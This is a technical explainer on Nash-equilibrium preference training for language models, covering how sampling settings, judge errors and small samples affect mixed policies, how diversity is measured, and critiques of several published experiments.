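The practical method also exaggerates the differences between responses. Win rates lie between zero and one, so before any rescaling, the theory's target for a pair is at most a 73% preference for the better response. The practical method instead treats the better response as certain to win. Rosset and colleagues justify this by rescaling the win rates and keeping only pairs with large rating gaps. Tsai and colleagues reply that a large rating gap on a 0-to-6 scale does not necessarily mean a large gap in win rate.

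Finally, the teacher's answers pull the model towards a particular style, a fixed target that the game doesn't have. GPT-4o's response was preferred in 23% to 67% of the new pairs in each round. Removing these responses lowered the adjusted win rate by about seven points.

### Chance, small samples and overconfident judges

Even an algorithm that converges in theory can move away from the mixture when its estimates are poor. Suppose two responses are exactly tied, so that any division between them is an equilibrium, and a single judge compares them at each step. Exact win rates would leave the policy unchanged, but each verdict moves the log odds by η/2 in one direction or the other. With η = 0.1, after 10,000 steps one response will typically be about 150 times as likely as the other. Nothing in the game reverses this drift, but a KL penalty does. With τ = 0.01 and an even reference policy,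 the same noise typically produces odds of only about 3 to 1.

Developers can detect this kind of collapse by repeating the training with different random seeds. If different runs collapse to different responses, chance is the likely cause. If every run collapses to the same response, the cause is more likely a bias in the judge, the starting model or the method.

A small sample can miss a preference cycle. If a model is already at the 50/30/20 equilibrium, five samples contain all three responses only about half the time. Otherwise they contain at most two, and a judge who knows the true preferences finds a clear winner or sees no difference. Even when all three appear, the estimated win rates can be wrong. With three copies of *a* and one each of *b* and *c*, the estimates are 49% for *a* and *b* and 54% for *c*. Training then favours *c*, although all three responses do equally well against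 the full policy.

Rare responses are affected most, because training cannot reward a response it never samples. A response with 5% probability is missing from five samples 77% of the time. It is a sign of this problem if the answers that disappear are ones the starting model rarely gave, even though the calculated equilibrium includes them. Tsai and colleagues varied the number of samples per prompt from one to seven, and the adjusted win rate changed by at most 2.1 points. They did not measure sample diversity, so this result does not show that five samples are enough to preserve a mixture.

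A judge can also strongly favor one response over another that differs only trivially. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that SPPO uses as its judge. PairRM often gave one response a large advantage even when the two had a similarity score above 0.9, where 1 means practically the same meaning.

SPPO magnifies such errors. It samples five responses, keeps the best and the worst, and trains the model to change the log probability of each in proportion to its win rate minus one half. Chen, Zhu and colleagues use a multiplier of 1,000. If the model met its targets, a lead of one percentage point in win rate would multiply a response's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in a single round. Many of these targets are impossible to meet because a probability cannot exceed one. Training still moves towards them, and nothing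 ensures that it stops near the equilibrium.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues link this overconfidence to a decline in performance over three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3-8B. The average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of ten, fell from 8.01 to 7.93, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, fell from 31.0% to 29.8%. These declines are small, and the model's adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 38.8%. There is stronger evidence that the judge is badly calibrated than that the model suffered a general collapse.

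Their remedy, S-SPPO, moves the judge's estimate towards one half when two responses are similar:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − S) · (estimated win rate − ½)

where S is the similarity score. An estimated win rate of 90% between responses with a similarity of 0.95 becomes 52%. A second term in the training objective pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With both changes, the MT-Bench score rose from 8.03 to 8.22 over three rounds, and the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 30.0% to 31.5%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues present the method as a protection against mode collapse, but these tests measure quality, not how varied the model's answers are.

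The corrected game is still valid, but its equilibrium can differ from the original game's. In the running example, suppose *a* and *b* take opposite positions in similar language, and the similarity model scores them 0.5. The correction halves the margin between them from 0.20 to 0.10. If it leaves the other margins unchanged, the Nash policy changes from 50/30/20 to 56/33/11, and *c* loses almost half its probability because of how *a* and *b* are worded. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose similarity models can miss a single negation. Developers can check both models. The judge's preference between paraphrases of the same answer should be close to 50%, and the similarity model should give low scores to answers that contradict each other.

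## Sampling from the model without losing the mixture

Suppose training has produced exactly the mixture calculated for the 35/40/25 example, which is 50% *a*, 30% *b* and 20% *c*. Users receive that mixture only if the software draws each token with the probability the model assigns it, and deployed software often changes these probabilities first. A *temperature* setting T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T below one favours likely tokens. *Top-p* truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. A developer may also use *best of n*, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

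The equilibrium guarantee applies to the distribution that results from all these steps. The table shows how each setting affects the mixture when every answer is a single token.

| Setting | *a* / *b* / *c* | Strongest opponent and its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 50 / 30 / 20% | all tie, 50% |
| Always the likeliest answer | 100 / 0 / 0% | *c*, 65% |
| T = 0.5 | 66 / 24 / 11% | *c*, 54% |
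| T = 2 | 42 / 32 / 26% | *b*, 52% |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0% | *a*, 54% |
| Best of 4 | 24 / 76 / 0% | *a*, 58% |

Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but also moves their distribution away from the equilibrium, so more variety at a high temperature is not evidence of a better mixture.

The last row uses the Bradley-Terry reward from the same example, which ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* last. Best of n returns *b* whenever at least one draw is *b*, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 51% for two draws, 76% for four and 94% for eight. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny lead in reward has the same effect as a large one. With enough draws, users get the reward maximizer's answer even from a Nash-trained model.

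### Token settings and whole responses

Real answers are usually many tokens long, and temperature is applied to each token separately. Suppose *a* begins with "Yes", while *b* and *c* both begin with "No". The first token is then split 50/50, and no temperature changes an even split. At T = 0.5, the split between *b* and *c* after "No" sharpens from 60/40 to 69/31, and the overall mixture becomes 50/35/15. Applying the same temperature to whole responses would give 66/24/11.

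Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two operations are equivalent. With α = 1/T, they weigh a possible next token differently:

whole responses: Σ p(y)^α

single tokens: (Σ p(y))^α

Both sums run over every response y that could follow from that token. For "No", the first formula gives 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 and the second gives 0.5² = 0.25. "Yes" gets 0.25 under both. Token-level temperature therefore favours openings that lead to many moderately likely responses more than sharpening whole responses does.

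Whole-response sharpening isn't neutral between positions either. If *a* has ten equally likely wordings while *b* and *c* have one each, squaring the response probabilities and renormalizing gives 16% *a*, 58% *b* and 26% *c*, because each wording of *a* starts at 5%. A token-level temperature of 0.5 gives the same result if all twelve wordings open with different tokens, but 66/24/11 if the first token settles the position. Always taking the likeliest token returns *b* if the opening tokens all differ and *a* if the first token settles the position.

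Sampling from the sharpened whole-response distribution also takes a lot of compute, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing samplers miss that distribution with realistic amounts of compute. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) instead train a model towards the sharpened distribution to improve reasoning. Their main experiments use an exponent of four, which would turn a 50/30/20 mixture into 87/11/2 if training reached its target. A developer who added this training after Nash training could lose the mixture even with ordinary sampling.

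The effect of truncation also depends on how each response is worded. Suppose *c* has five possible opening tokens with 4% each, while *a* and *b* have one opening each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three of the five, which cuts *c* from 20% to 13%. *Min-p*, another common rule, discards tokens whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. At a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 5%, so all five of *c*'s openings are discarded.

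Truncation changes only the wording once the text has settled on a position, but if the position emerges gradually, small changes at each step can accumulate. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares truncation that rescales probabilities at every token with a version that rescales them once over whole texts, and proves that the divergence between the two can grow in proportion to the maximum length.

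Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal such changes. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, ran min-p and top-p on the same mathematics problems, coupling the random draws to keep the two outputs identical for as long as possible. The texts still diverged within 1,024 tokens in about 94% of cases, but accuracy differed by at most 2.4 percentage points across eight pairs of settings. This shows that stable accuracy is weak evidence about the distribution of responses. It doesn't show that positions changed, because different texts can express the same answer.

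### Checking a deployed model

A reader with access to a model can test for these effects by sending one prompt several hundred times, each in a fresh conversation, at T = 1 with truncation off, and then repeating this at the settings users get. Someone who doesn't know which setting produced which response should then group the responses by meaning. If the expected mixture appears only at T = 1, the users' decoding settings removed it. If it is missing from both sets, the problem is probably in training or in the calculated equilibrium.

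About 200 responses per setting are usually enough to tell 50/30/20 from 66/24/11, but it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 1% at least once. Commercial providers may not disclose every sampling setting, and some don't let users choose the temperature. In those cases, an outsider can measure what users receive but not the trained policy.

The prompt has to stay the same across samples because pooled answers to different versions can look like a mixture. If a model always picks the first option, reversing the options in half the prompts gives a 50/50 split, even though the model answers every prompt deterministically.

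### Reasoning about a mixed strategy

A model can have a mixed policy even if its reasoning never mentions randomizing. When it reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write. That reasoning is partly random, and different chains of reasoning can lead to different answers. A model may also write that it should mix its answers and still give the same one every time.

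In November 2026, Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with matching pennies, a game in which one player, Row, wants the two choices to match and the other, Column, wants them to differ. This version gives Row an extra prize for matching on Top and Left. With a base prize of $10 and a prize multiplier of eight, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
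| Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row's large prize changes only Column's mixture, because each player must mix so that the other gains nothing by switching.

Foster tested six models, three with open weights and three commercial. The models played both roles, with three base prizes and prize multipliers of two, four and eight. Each prompt had twelve versions, which varied the letters naming the actions and their order. The models got either 40 or 10 attempts at each version, each in a new conversation. The prompt did not give the equilibrium or ask for random play. In a further condition, the models could request random numbers from a tool.

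The table gives the results with reasoning at a multiplier of eight, first without the tool and then with it.

| Model | Top as Row (equilibrium 50%) | Left as Column (equilibrium 12.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99%, then 74% | 2%, then 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100%, then 99% | 15%, then 9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97%, then 53% | 47%, then 31% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95%, then 55% | 17%, then 11% |
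| GPT-6 Luna | 98%, then 58% | 23%, then 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99%, then 78% | 0%, then 0% |

Without the tool, every model as Row chose the action offering the large prize, as did 96% of people in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios. Foster read 68 replies in full. All 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku calculated an equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. By Foster's coding, 45 of them stated the mixture correctly. One Gemma reply noted that equilibrium meant flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". As Column, some replies chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, while others treated the actions as equally good and chose Left because it gave the players more money in total.

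Haiku's 17% for Left is close to the equilibrium, but Foster read 20 of its replies and found no randomizing in any of them. The variation came from two competing arguments, so a near-equilibrium frequency doesn't show that a model is deliberately playing a mixed strategy. With a multiplier of two, both roles should split evenly, and the pooled shares were close to 50%. But as Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, so its even split came entirely from reversing the order of the actions in the prompts.

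As in the preference game, always choosing one action hurts a player only when an opponent can learn the pattern. Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and tested that action on the other half. Without the tool, the opponent earned 16% to 56% more than at equilibrium. With it, the opponent's gain was indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna, and about 4% to 14% for the rest. Gemma requested a number in only 7% of its decisions at the two higher multipliers, so the tool helped it little.

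### Following a requested distribution

Foster's second task removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use. When reasoning was enabled and the probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely action every time. Luna chose the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instruction. Showing the models their earlier choices led several of them to alternate or fill a quota. With the random-number tool, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce.

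Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested the same proportions as our running example. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose among three options with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and it chose them about 98, 2 and 1% of the time. Foster's results show that the problem persists in newer models.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to preserve the mixture. On some prompts, the model put so much probability on one answer that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, while the provider allowed at most 2. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. When they asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution in a single reply, its average error was 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every method that drew one answer at a time.

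They also tested OLMo-2, an open model, at successive stages of training. Its average error rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. These stages build on one another, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them. Performance also declined in Mistral 7B, whose instruction training reportedly used no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that method cannot be the only cause.

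These experiments test whether a model can turn numbers in a prompt into output probabilities. Nash training changes the probabilities directly, so a model can be trained to give 50/30/20 on some prompt without being able to state those numbers or explain the game. A model that fails to simulate a coin flip on request could therefore still have learned a mixture. Neither study trained models on a preference game. Their results are still a reason to check for a mixture by repeated sampling, since ordinary training often leaves one answer dominant and a model's description of how varied its answers are may be wrong.

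### Computing the mixture at sampling time

Software can also calculate the mixture and make the random choice itself. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes *Best-of-Nash*, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws N responses to a prompt, compares every pair using a preference model, and solves the linear program described earlier to give each response a probability. The software can then draw one response according to these probabilities.

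In the 35/40/25 example, an accurate preference model would give a 50/30/20 mixture whenever all three answers appear among the samples, regardless of how often the original model produces each one. If the original model produces *c* only 5% of the time, there is about a 4% chance that *c* won't appear in 64 samples.

A faster version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated updates and returns their average. Averaging is difficult for trained networks, but here it only means averaging N numbers.

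The guarantee for Best-of-Nash depends on the preference model's typical error, ε, and on C, which is one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. The duality gap is at most 3εC if the number of samples, N, is at least 4C log(2/ε). If the original model gives the three answers 50, 30 and 20% of the time and ε is 0.01, C is five. With 106 samples, the best opponent then wins at most 57.5% of the time. For a thousand equally likely responses, the same error gives a bound of 30, but the gap can never exceed one. The guarantee is therefore of little use for long texts, whose rarest responses are even less likely. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

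The practical results are better than the bound suggests. With 64 samples from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 63% to 74% on summarization and from 44% to 69% on HelpSteer2, a set of general requests. Each prompt required 2,016 pairwise comparisons. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 samples, Best-of-Nash won 68% of the time, compared with 64% for best of n with a reward model.

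Choosing the response with the highest average win rate under the same preference model did almost as well as Best-of-Nash. In 73.8% of the 64-sample sets, that response also beat every other one, so the equilibrium was pure. Users can still see varied answers because each request draws new samples and may produce a different winner, but that variety comes from the original model's sampling. At most about a quarter of the sets had a mixed equilibrium, and some of the preference cycles behind those mixtures may reflect errors in the preference model.

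## Measuring diversity and reading the published results

Quality scores cannot show whether a mixture survived training and sampling, because they rate one response at a time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the usual pattern in a collapsing model: its reward rises, its KL divergence stabilizes, and each response scores well. Detecting the loss of diversity requires sampling many responses to the same prompt and comparing them. A language model judge can detect part of the loss if it is explicitly asked about variety.

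### What each measure captures

*Self-BLEU* measures repeated wording across responses to the same prompt. BLEU, a score from machine translation, is based on how many short word sequences in a text also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the responses, with each one compared against the others. It equals one when every response has an exact copy in the sample and approaches zero when the responses share almost no phrases, so a lower score means more variety.

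*Embedding distance* uses a separate model to turn each response into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and averages the distance between pairs of responses. It handles paraphrases better than Self-BLEU. But responses that take opposite positions in similar language can get similar numbers, a weakness that Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged in their similarity model.

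To compute *entropy over meanings*, people or a model first group the responses that mean the same thing. The measure is the Shannon entropy of the groups' shares. Its exponential gives an effective number of answers, which is 1 for a model that has collapsed to one answer, 3 for an even split among three answers and 2.8 for a 50/30/20 mixture.

These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose we ask two models, four times each, whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Model 1 answers "Yes, ban cars from the centre", "A ban would be a good idea", "I support closing downtown to traffic" and "Keeping vehicles out makes sense". Model 2 answers "The city should ban cars from its centre" twice and "The city should not ban cars from its centre" twice.

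| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of positions | 1 | 2 |

Model 1 always gives the same advice, but no two of its responses share even two consecutive words, so it gets the best possible Self-BLEU score for diversity. Model 2 gets the worst possible score, although it divides its answers evenly between the two sides.

The entropy of whole responses mixes up the same two things:

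entropy of responses = entropy of meanings + average entropy of wordings within a meaning

A model that always takes the same position, but words it in sixteen equally likely ways, has four bits of entropy, all from wording. That is more than a model with two equally likely positions and a single wording for each, which has one bit, all from position. Training can therefore eliminate a position while total entropy rises, if the model learns more ways to phrase the remaining positions. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found a related mismatch in image generators, where the usual estimate of policy entropy stayed nearly constant during preference training while the visible variety of the images collapsed. The paper traces the constant estimate to a fixed schedule for the noise that the generator adds at each step.

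Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most common. A 20/30/50 mixture has the same entropy as a 50/30/20 mixture, so anyone testing for a particular equilibrium has to report each answer's share.

Another approach is to compare a model's answers with a population's. The distance between them is the amount of probability that would have to move to make them match. This measure gives an awkward result for Nash training in the 35/40/25 example.

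| Policy (*a* / *b* / *c*) | Effective number of answers | Distance from users' first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer, 0 / 100 / 0% | 1.0 | 60 points |
| Nash policy, 50 / 30 / 20% | 2.8 | 15 points |
| Even split, 33 / 33 / 33% | 3.0 | 8 points |
| Random dictatorship, 35 / 40 / 25% | 2.9 | 0 points |

In this example, an even split, which ignores preferences entirely, is closer to the population's answer shares than the exact equilibrium is. Agreement with answer shares is the right measure for preference matching, but a Nash-trained model that scored perfectly on it here would not have reached the equilibrium it was trained to find.

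All of these measures need enough responses per prompt. With 16 responses, the standard error of a 50% share is 12.5 percentage points, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low. The fraction of response pairs with the same meaning is a simple alternative. For any number of responses, its expected value is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.38 for the 50/30/20 mixture, 0.33 for an even three-way split and 1 for a collapsed model. Sixteen responses contain 120 pairs, and averaging over many prompts reduces the remaining noise.

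### What the summarization results measured

The summarization experiments by Munos and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They compared 14 models in pairs, drawing 2,000 samples for each pair and using PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat the reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play beat it 48.9% of the time, which is about even given the margin of error of about two points. Every trained model beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, so that comparison reveals little about how the trained models differ.

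The results section and the experimental appendix report how often models win and how accurately the preference and reward models predict human choices, but not how varied the summaries were. The preference model was also slightly more accurate than the reward model (about 78% versus 76%), so some of the advantage may come from better training data for the policy rather than from the game.

A diversity measurement on these models would have been hard to interpret. After trying several values, Munos and colleagues set τ to 0.05 for reward training and 0.008 for Nash training. Near an even split, 0.05 in reward units corresponds to about 0.0125 in win-rate units, so the Nash models trained under a somewhat weaker penalty. How far each model moved from the reference policy depends on the whole training run, and the experimental appendix gives no divergences.

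Maura-Rivero and colleagues later summarized this experiment as showing that Nash-MD outperforms the reward-based baseline. The best Nash-MD model did have a higher win rate than the baseline, but Munos and colleagues did not claim that Nash-MD was superior.

### The 60.55% win rate

The March 2025 version of the paper by Liu and colleagues pairs its theorems about mixing with an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They train the model on 2,048 prompts with a new algorithm, Nash Rejection Sampling (Nash-RS). On 512 other prompts, the trained model beats the original 60.55% of the time.

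The comparison with reward training is much closer. Liu and colleagues also trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO beat the original model 57.4% of the time, and Nash-RS beat PPO 49.0% of the time. With 512 prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the two methods were indistinguishable.

The experiment could not have confirmed the theorems about mixing. Liu and colleagues had no suitable preference model, so they used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert reward model scores into win rates. With win rates of this kind, the game itself does not require a mixed strategy. Neither the results nor the experimental appendix includes a diversity measure. The KL coefficients also differed, at 0.15 for Nash-RS and 0.01 for PPO, so any difference in diversity would have been hard to attribute to the game.

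The printed algorithm also has an error in its acceptance rule. Nash-RS is meant to train the model against the best reply to its current policy π. To sample from that best reply, it draws a response y′ from the reference policy and randomly accepts or rejects it. The probability of acceptance should be exp(−P(π ≻ y′) / τ), which favours responses that the current policy rarely beats, but the printed rule uses one minus that probability.

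| Response from the reference policy, at τ = 0.1 | Correct acceptance | Printed acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy beats it 10% of the time | 37% | 63% |
| Current policy beats it 50% of the time | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Under the printed rule, the opponent resembles the reference policy but gives its strongest replies less often. The model would then learn to beat its starting point instead of approaching an equilibrium. A 60.55% win rate against the original model measures how well it beats that starting point. The error seems to be more than a typo, because the paper's estimate of the acceptance rate also follows the printed rule. The released code may still implement the correct version, so readers should check it before relying on the result.

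### Self-BLEU with and without a penalty

*RSPO*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compares plain SPPO with versions that add different reference penalties. The paper trains Mistral-7B-Instruct for three iterations with PairRM as the judge. It measures diversity by drawing 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and computing Self-BLEU on the first 200 tokens of each response.

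| Penalty towards the reference policy | Self-BLEU after iterations 1, 2 and 3 | Adjusted win rate after iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.751, 0.754, 0.758 | 28.5% |
| Reverse KL | 0.747, 0.730, 0.691 | 34.2% |
| Reverse and forward KL | 0.747, 0.743, 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Chi-squared | 0.745, 0.740, 0.739 | 30.0% |

Reverse KL is the usual KL penalty, while the chi-squared divergence penalizes large departures more heavily. Without a penalty, the responses became very slightly more alike. With reverse KL, they became noticeably more varied and the win rate also rose, so the added variety did not reduce quality here.

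The paper also includes a synthetic case in which responses are points on a plane and all the points in one region are equally good. Unpenalized self-play converges to a single point in that region, while the penalized version keeps producing points from several parts of it. The penalty here pulls towards a uniform reference policy, which rewards spreading out. The example fits the earlier analysis of exact ties and is direct evidence against the claim that self-play alone prevents collapse.

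The language model results are harder to explain. *RSPO* suggests that reverse KL can add variety when the reference policy already favours several kinds of response. But responses grew longer as the reverse KL penalty increased, even though the starting model wrote shorter ones, which suggests that the penalty did more than hold the model near its starting point. Part of the change in Self-BLEU may therefore reflect a new style. The starting model's score would show whether the penalty preserved variety or created it, but the diversity table omits that score.

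It also has only one value per setting, from a single run, so we can't tell how much of a 0.056 drop would recur with another random seed. The Self-BLEU figures cover only three iterations, which may be too few to show a collapse. In a longer run without a penalty, the adjusted win rate peaked at 29.2% after the third iteration and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while the average response nearly doubled in length.

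Many AlpacaEval prompts have one correct or obvious answer, so Self-BLEU on these prompts mostly measures differences in phrasing. The results do not show whether the model took more positions on disputed questions.

In the table, self-play runs with a reverse KL penalty produced more varied text than otherwise similar runs without one. The table does not show whether training on a game produces more variety than training on a reward, because every row is a self-play method. A reward-trained model with the same penalty might have improved just as much. It is also unknown how often PairRM's preferences over these responses form a cycle at the top, and therefore for how many prompts the game's equilibrium is a mixture.

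### Three colours in "Jackpot!"

Maura-Rivero and colleagues observed a mixture in a language model. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google without instruction training, to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. Simulated voters supplied 2,048 comparisons. The researchers trained one copy of the model with PPO on a reward fitted to these comparisons, and another with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues.

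With the five voters from the earlier example, the reward-trained copy almost always answered red, and the SPO copy almost always answered blue, the Condorcet winner. When green was not an option, both answered blue. With the preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla, the SPO copy named each colour about a third of the time, while the reward-trained copy always answered green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that green was an arbitrary result of that run.

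The design avoids most of the measurement problems above. Each colour is a different answer, so the shares directly show what users would receive. The preferences also contain a known cycle. The theory predicts all of these results.

However, the two copies trained under different conditions. The KL coefficient was zero for both, but the appendix lists two other measures to increase variety only for SPO. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raised SPO's entropy coefficient, which rewards the model for spreading its probability across colours, and filled 10% of each training batch with colours drawn evenly from the three. They also trained SPO for 30 epochs and PPO for four, although they say they chose the settings to make the comparison fair.

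These aids cannot explain everything, because the SPO copy still settled on blue when blue was the Condorcet winner. But in the cycle no colour has an overall lead, so even a weak reward for entropy can keep the model choosing each colour a third of the time. The even draws also keep every colour in the training data. The equilibrium and the entropy bonus both favour the same mixture, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

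An uneven cycle could help separate the effect of the game from that of the entropy bonus. With the 35/40/25 preferences, the game should pull the model towards 50/30/20 and the entropy bonus should pull it towards 33/33/33. Running PPO with the same entropy coefficient and the same evenly drawn colours would show how much variety these two settings produce without the game.

### Stronger reward-based competitors

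Plain reward maximization is a weak baseline for diversity, and several methods that use no preference game now aim for diversity directly. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximizes entropy while requiring quality to stay above a set level. In its experiments, responses were more varied than with standard reward training, at competitive quality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) also reports more varied generations from its method than from standard training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes FlowRL, which trains a model to give responses in proportion to a normalized reward instead of maximizing the reward.

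If Nash training produced more variety than PPO but no more than these methods, a developer who only wanted varied outputs would have little reason to use it. The distinctive prediction about Nash training is which answers appear, and how often, when preferences form a cycle.

### A decisive test

To test that prediction, an experimenter can start with a small set of answers and control users' preferences among them. Three kinds of prompt are enough. The first uses the 35/40/25 population. The second is a control that changes only the 25% of users who like *c* best, so that they rank *b* second instead of *a*, which makes *b* a Condorcet winner. On the third, users are evenly split on every pair. The table shows the percentages of *a*, *b* and *c* that each method should end up producing when any KL penalty on the Nash or reward policy becomes very weak.

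| Prompt | Nash training | Reward training | Preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 31 / 40 / 29 |
| Condorcet winner | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 20 / 54 / 26 |
| Exact ties | no prediction | no prediction | 33 / 33 / 33 |

The control prompt is as important as the cyclic one because its tied preferences show what each training procedure does when no answer is favored. If a Nash-trained model gives varied answers to both prompts, the variety probably comes from the penalty, an entropy bonus or incomplete training.

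All methods should share the same starting model, comparisons, batch sizes and exploration settings. Some runs should begin with a model that strongly favours one answer, because a model that starts near an even split can look successful without learning anything. Experimenters also need to measure how varied the starting model's answers are, since instruction-trained models can already be close to collapse.

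The same value of τ does not impose the same penalty across methods, so researchers should run each method at a range of values. They should then match runs by their divergence from the reference policy and track how the answer shares change as the penalty weakens.

With about 300 responses per prompt, the standard error of a 50% share is about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish these predictions. The responses should come from the final checkpoint, with the same sampling settings and blind grouping as in the earlier check of a deployed model. The report should include both the shares and the strongest opponent's win rate, which ought to be close to 50% at equilibrium.

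Each method also needs at least five runs with different random seeds, and the analysis has to calculate diversity within each run before averaging. Suppose reward training on a three-colour cycle always collapses, but to a random colour. Pooling answers from many runs would give about a third of each colour, the same as a perfect mixture, even though each model gives only one colour. Five runs are also enough to tell chance from bias, because all five would collapse to the same colour by chance only about 1% of the time.

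Success on such prompts would show that an algorithm can teach a language model a mixture. To test whether this matters in ordinary use, researchers would need disputed questions on which real people's preferences form a cycle. They could sort a model's answers to each question into positions and collect about 400 judgments for every pair of positions. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so a 60–40 majority would be four standard errors from an even split. A separate panel should confirm each cycle, because a search through hundreds of questions will find some false cycles by chance. Before training the language model, the researchers should also check that the learned preference model reproduces the cycle when each pair of answers is presented in both orders.

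The number of disputed questions that pass this screening would be an important result. If only one in a hundred has a confirmed cycle at the top, real disagreement would lead a perfectly trained Nash policy without a penalty to mix positions on only about 1% of disputed questions, ignoring ties.

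## Working out what minority groups receive

A model can give varied answers to a question and still never give the one that a large group of users wants. Measures of diversity cannot reveal this, because they describe the answers and not the people who receive them. Finding out who benefits from a mixture takes three steps:

1. List the groups of users, with each group's share of the population and its ranking of the possible answers.
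2. Combine the rankings into a preference matrix and compute the Nash policy.
3. For each group, add up how often the policy gives its first choice, its second choice and so on, down to its last.

The listed answers should be distinct positions, so that a group doesn't count a reworded version of its favourite as a loss. For a deployed model, the third step uses the shares found by repeated sampling instead of the Nash policy.

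### A 51–49 split

Suppose that 51% of users prefer *a* to *b*, the other 49% prefer *b*, and there is no KL penalty. Then *a* is the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy gives it all the probability.

| Group | Share of users | Gets first choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 51% | 100% | 0% |
| *b* over *a* | 49% | 0% | 100% |

The game's equilibrium never gives the 49% the answer they prefer, though adding a KL penalty would give it to them some of the time. Swamy and colleagues' statement that the equilibrium never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy is therefore wrong for this prompt.

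The same thing happened with a trained model in the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues. The self-play model settled on blue, which was the last choice of two of the five simulated voters. The reward-trained model settled on red, which was nobody's last choice.

Halpern and colleagues explain that reward training ranks answers by average win rate, which favours broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and that critics say this rewards blandness. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the blue result as the success because they think a model should give the answer that a majority ranks first. That aim is defensible, but it is majority rule, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same equilibrium protects minorities.

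### An uneven cycle

In the 35/40/25 example there is no majority favourite, and the Nash policy answers *a* 50% of the time, *b* 30% and *c* 20%.

| Group's ranking | Share of users | Gets first choice | Gets second choice | Gets last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 35% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 40% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 25% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All users | 100% | 34.5% | 31% | 34.5% |

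The largest group gets its worst answer half the time, more often than either smaller group does. Across all users, people get their first choice exactly as often as their last. This holds for any three-way cycle among users who rank the answers, because the Nash policy ties with each of the three answers and so also ties with a model that picks one at random. If users got their first choice more often than their last, the Nash policy would beat that model.

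By this count the reward maximizer, which always answers *b*, does better. It gives 40% of users their first choice, 35% their second and 25% their last. But the same 25% get their last choice every time. Always answering *a* would do this to the 40%, and always answering *c* to the 35%. The mixture avoids giving any group its last choice every time.
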